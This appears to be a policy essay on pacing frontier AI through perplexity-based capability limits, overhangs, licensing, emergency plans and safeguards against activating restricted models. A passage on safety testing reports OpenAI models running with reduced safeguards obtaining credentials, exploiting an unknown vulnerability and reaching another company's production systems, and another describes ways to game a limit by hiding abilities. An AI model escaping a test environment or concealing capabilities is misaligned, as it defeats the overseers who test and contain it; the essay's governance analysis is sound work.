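In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on how capable models may become, whatever their purpose. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested perplexity as a yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If p_i is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, the loss over N fragments is L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i, and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

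Pachocki argued that most of a model's abilities draw on this general skill at prediction, so developers could use it to compare their progress. Under his proposal, they would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called more broadly for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The education technologist Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, criticised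 the word "evolving" and called the proposal a way "of saying there are no limits".

A limit of this kind would need frequent review. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss in less than four months at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

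Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks well. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

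Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A limit on loss alone would have allowed that whole improvement.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a company could game a limit on perplexity. It could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every fragment containing a Z a probability of zero, and its perplexity would be infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

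They also describe an overhang, the unused progress that builds up if companies may not train stronger models but may keep improving their methods. A rival could steal this progress. If the companies relaxed the standard or one of them broke it, capabilities could jump back to near their earlier trend. A limit on training therefore leaves methods in reserve, much as a ban on use leaves a finished system in reserve. In a crisis, the delay would be the time needed for one training run, because the research would already be complete.

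Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, a condition Pachocki's post does not mention. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and the companies might lift the limit gradually or never. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on training methods as well. Another option is to cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defines this work so that doubtful cases count as capability work. But in an emergency, a company could switch computing power back to capability work faster than it could invent new methods.

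Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, and he presents them as drawbacks to mitigate. A more serious weakness in a crisis is that the limits would be promises between companies. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. A government that believed its rival was about to cross a limit could press a company to cross it first, as the Department of Defense pressed Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. This would at least make governments parties to the promise.

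### Arguments for building and restricting

The best argument for building strong models but restricting them is that attackers will have such models anyway. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Defenders benefit from the same skills. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the agent found it in time for SQLite's developers to fix it.

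Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and they want smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of it. Their argument supports access for vetted defenders, and vetting could admit a hospital's security team while excluding an anonymous account. The argument is harder to reconcile with a ban on release, because they recommend open-weight models as a hedge. No foreign government can switch off a copy that a country already runs itself, and Barnett fears such models for the same reason. The two positions conflict only over models dangerous enough to count as catastrophic, and there is not yet an agreed test for that.

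Safety research also needs a model to test. When the British and American government AI institutes assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they compared it with closed American models whose safeguards they had disabled to measure the most the models could do. But testing carries its own risk. That month OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in an environment the company believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Even if they are right, a restricted model did harm although no official had activated it.

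The third argument is that a country which stops will only fall behind. On a test of 41 recent browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network, it completed the full attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A limit that only American companies observed would therefore give defenders about half a year.

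History also suggests that limiting access encourages others to copy the technology. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, after the methods had spread through publications and free software. It also kept the ability to deny others its satellite navigation signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China each built their own system. Barnett accepts the point about rivals and therefore insists that restraint be global. Two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so an agreement would need few parties at first, but those two have little trust in each other.

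### Licences and emergency plans

Under US law, officials can cut off a model faster than they can set up a system for licensing models. The June 2026 directive rested on a 2018 export-control law and was issued in one letter. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that a licensing system would need a new act of Congress, because courts require clear authority from Congress for such important rules. They consider licences for training, release of weights and access through a company's servers. They draw on aircraft certification, the staged approval of new medicines, and nuclear regulation, which requires separate permits to build a reactor and to run it.

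Mark and Scher think such licences would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because model weights are probably not protected speech. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They mention that emergency powers may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but they want licensing in place long before one. Their main doubt is that agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

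People would also ask a licensing agency for exceptions. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency, as it did for the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. Most people regard that as a success. If an AI agency had the same power, officials who wanted to use a forbidden model in a crisis would have to persuade only that agency.

China has gone further in putting AI into its general emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious disease. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and a national standards committee has applied this scheme to generative AI, with four levels of severity. Zhang and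 colleagues propose that developers state in advance which tests they will run, which results would trigger action and what they would then do. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory already works this way. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop development or release.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes a similar proposal for the United States. Before a public launch, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The regime covers models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the escape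 of an OpenAI model from the company's test environment.

These plans deal with emergencies that AI causes, and they give developers reasons to add safeguards. They set no threshold or procedure for removing safeguards because of a war or a terrorist attack, and an official who wanted to do so could argue that the plans did not apply. A complete plan would specify who may lift a limit, what evidence they need and the date the limit returns.

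### Safeguards that leave the model in place

If a model already exists, lawmakers can still make activation harder. Four of the usual safeguards have a record from earlier crises:

| Safeguard | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prior approval | The US surveillance court narrowed the collection of internet metadata in 2004 | The same court approved bulk telephone records in a ten-page order in 2006 |
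| Automatic expiry | Israel's phone tracing law lapsed in July 2021 | Congress made 14 of the 16 temporary Patriot Act powers permanent |
| Deletion | Singapore deleted nearly all its contact-tracing data in 2023 | Contractors kept the code of Total Information Awareness |
| Emergency rules agreed in advance | South Korea's 2015 law let it trace contacts quickly in 2020 | President Bush went round FISA's emergency procedure in 2001 |

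Prior approval worked best when the approver knew the facts and gained nothing by agreeing. The chairman of Israel's intelligence subcommittee stopped demanding proof that the tracing was necessary when he was about to become foreign minister. The maker of a frontier model and a judge or regulator could each hold one of the two keys needed to use the unrestricted version. The failure of Germany's Luca app suggests that at least one keyholder should have a duty to ask for evidence. The approver must also be reachable at night, since officials tend to avoid a procedure they find too slow.

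An expiry date could be a stronger limit on AI than it was on surveillance powers. If the model runs on the maker's servers, the maker can issue access that stops working on a set date, so officials would have to act to keep it. The maker could not cut off a copy on the government's own servers this way. Any grace period should be much shorter than the nine months allowed under Section 702.

A duty to delete suits the data around a model, such as files an agency uploaded or profiles the model compiled, but it cannot be relied on to remove the weights, for the reasons Barnett gives.

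No crisis has tested a public register of restricted systems. The nearest evidence comes from cases where publicity helped, as when Congress ended Total Information Awareness after press coverage. Frontier models would be easier to list than police cameras, because few companies make them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a first step toward such a register. It reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A register meant to prevent activation would also need to list each unrestricted version, who may use it and who last used it.

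The simple model gives a rough idea of what these safeguards could achieve together. A stored tool with a 0.5 chance of activation in a crisis and a 0.8 chance of staying on each year is in use for 3.5 years out of 20. If an independent approver refuses half the requests, that falls to 1.9 years. If expiry instead cuts the yearly chance of staying on to 0.5, it falls to 1.8 years. With both safeguards it falls to 0.9 years, close to the 0.8 years for a tool that has neither safeguard but that officials must first build. The inputs are invented, and the model assumes that officials respect the approver's refusal, though President Bush and Israel's caretaker government acted without waiting for a decision. The model also leaves out theft and release, which matter little for a city's cameras but are a serious risk for an AI model whose weights would fit on one disk.
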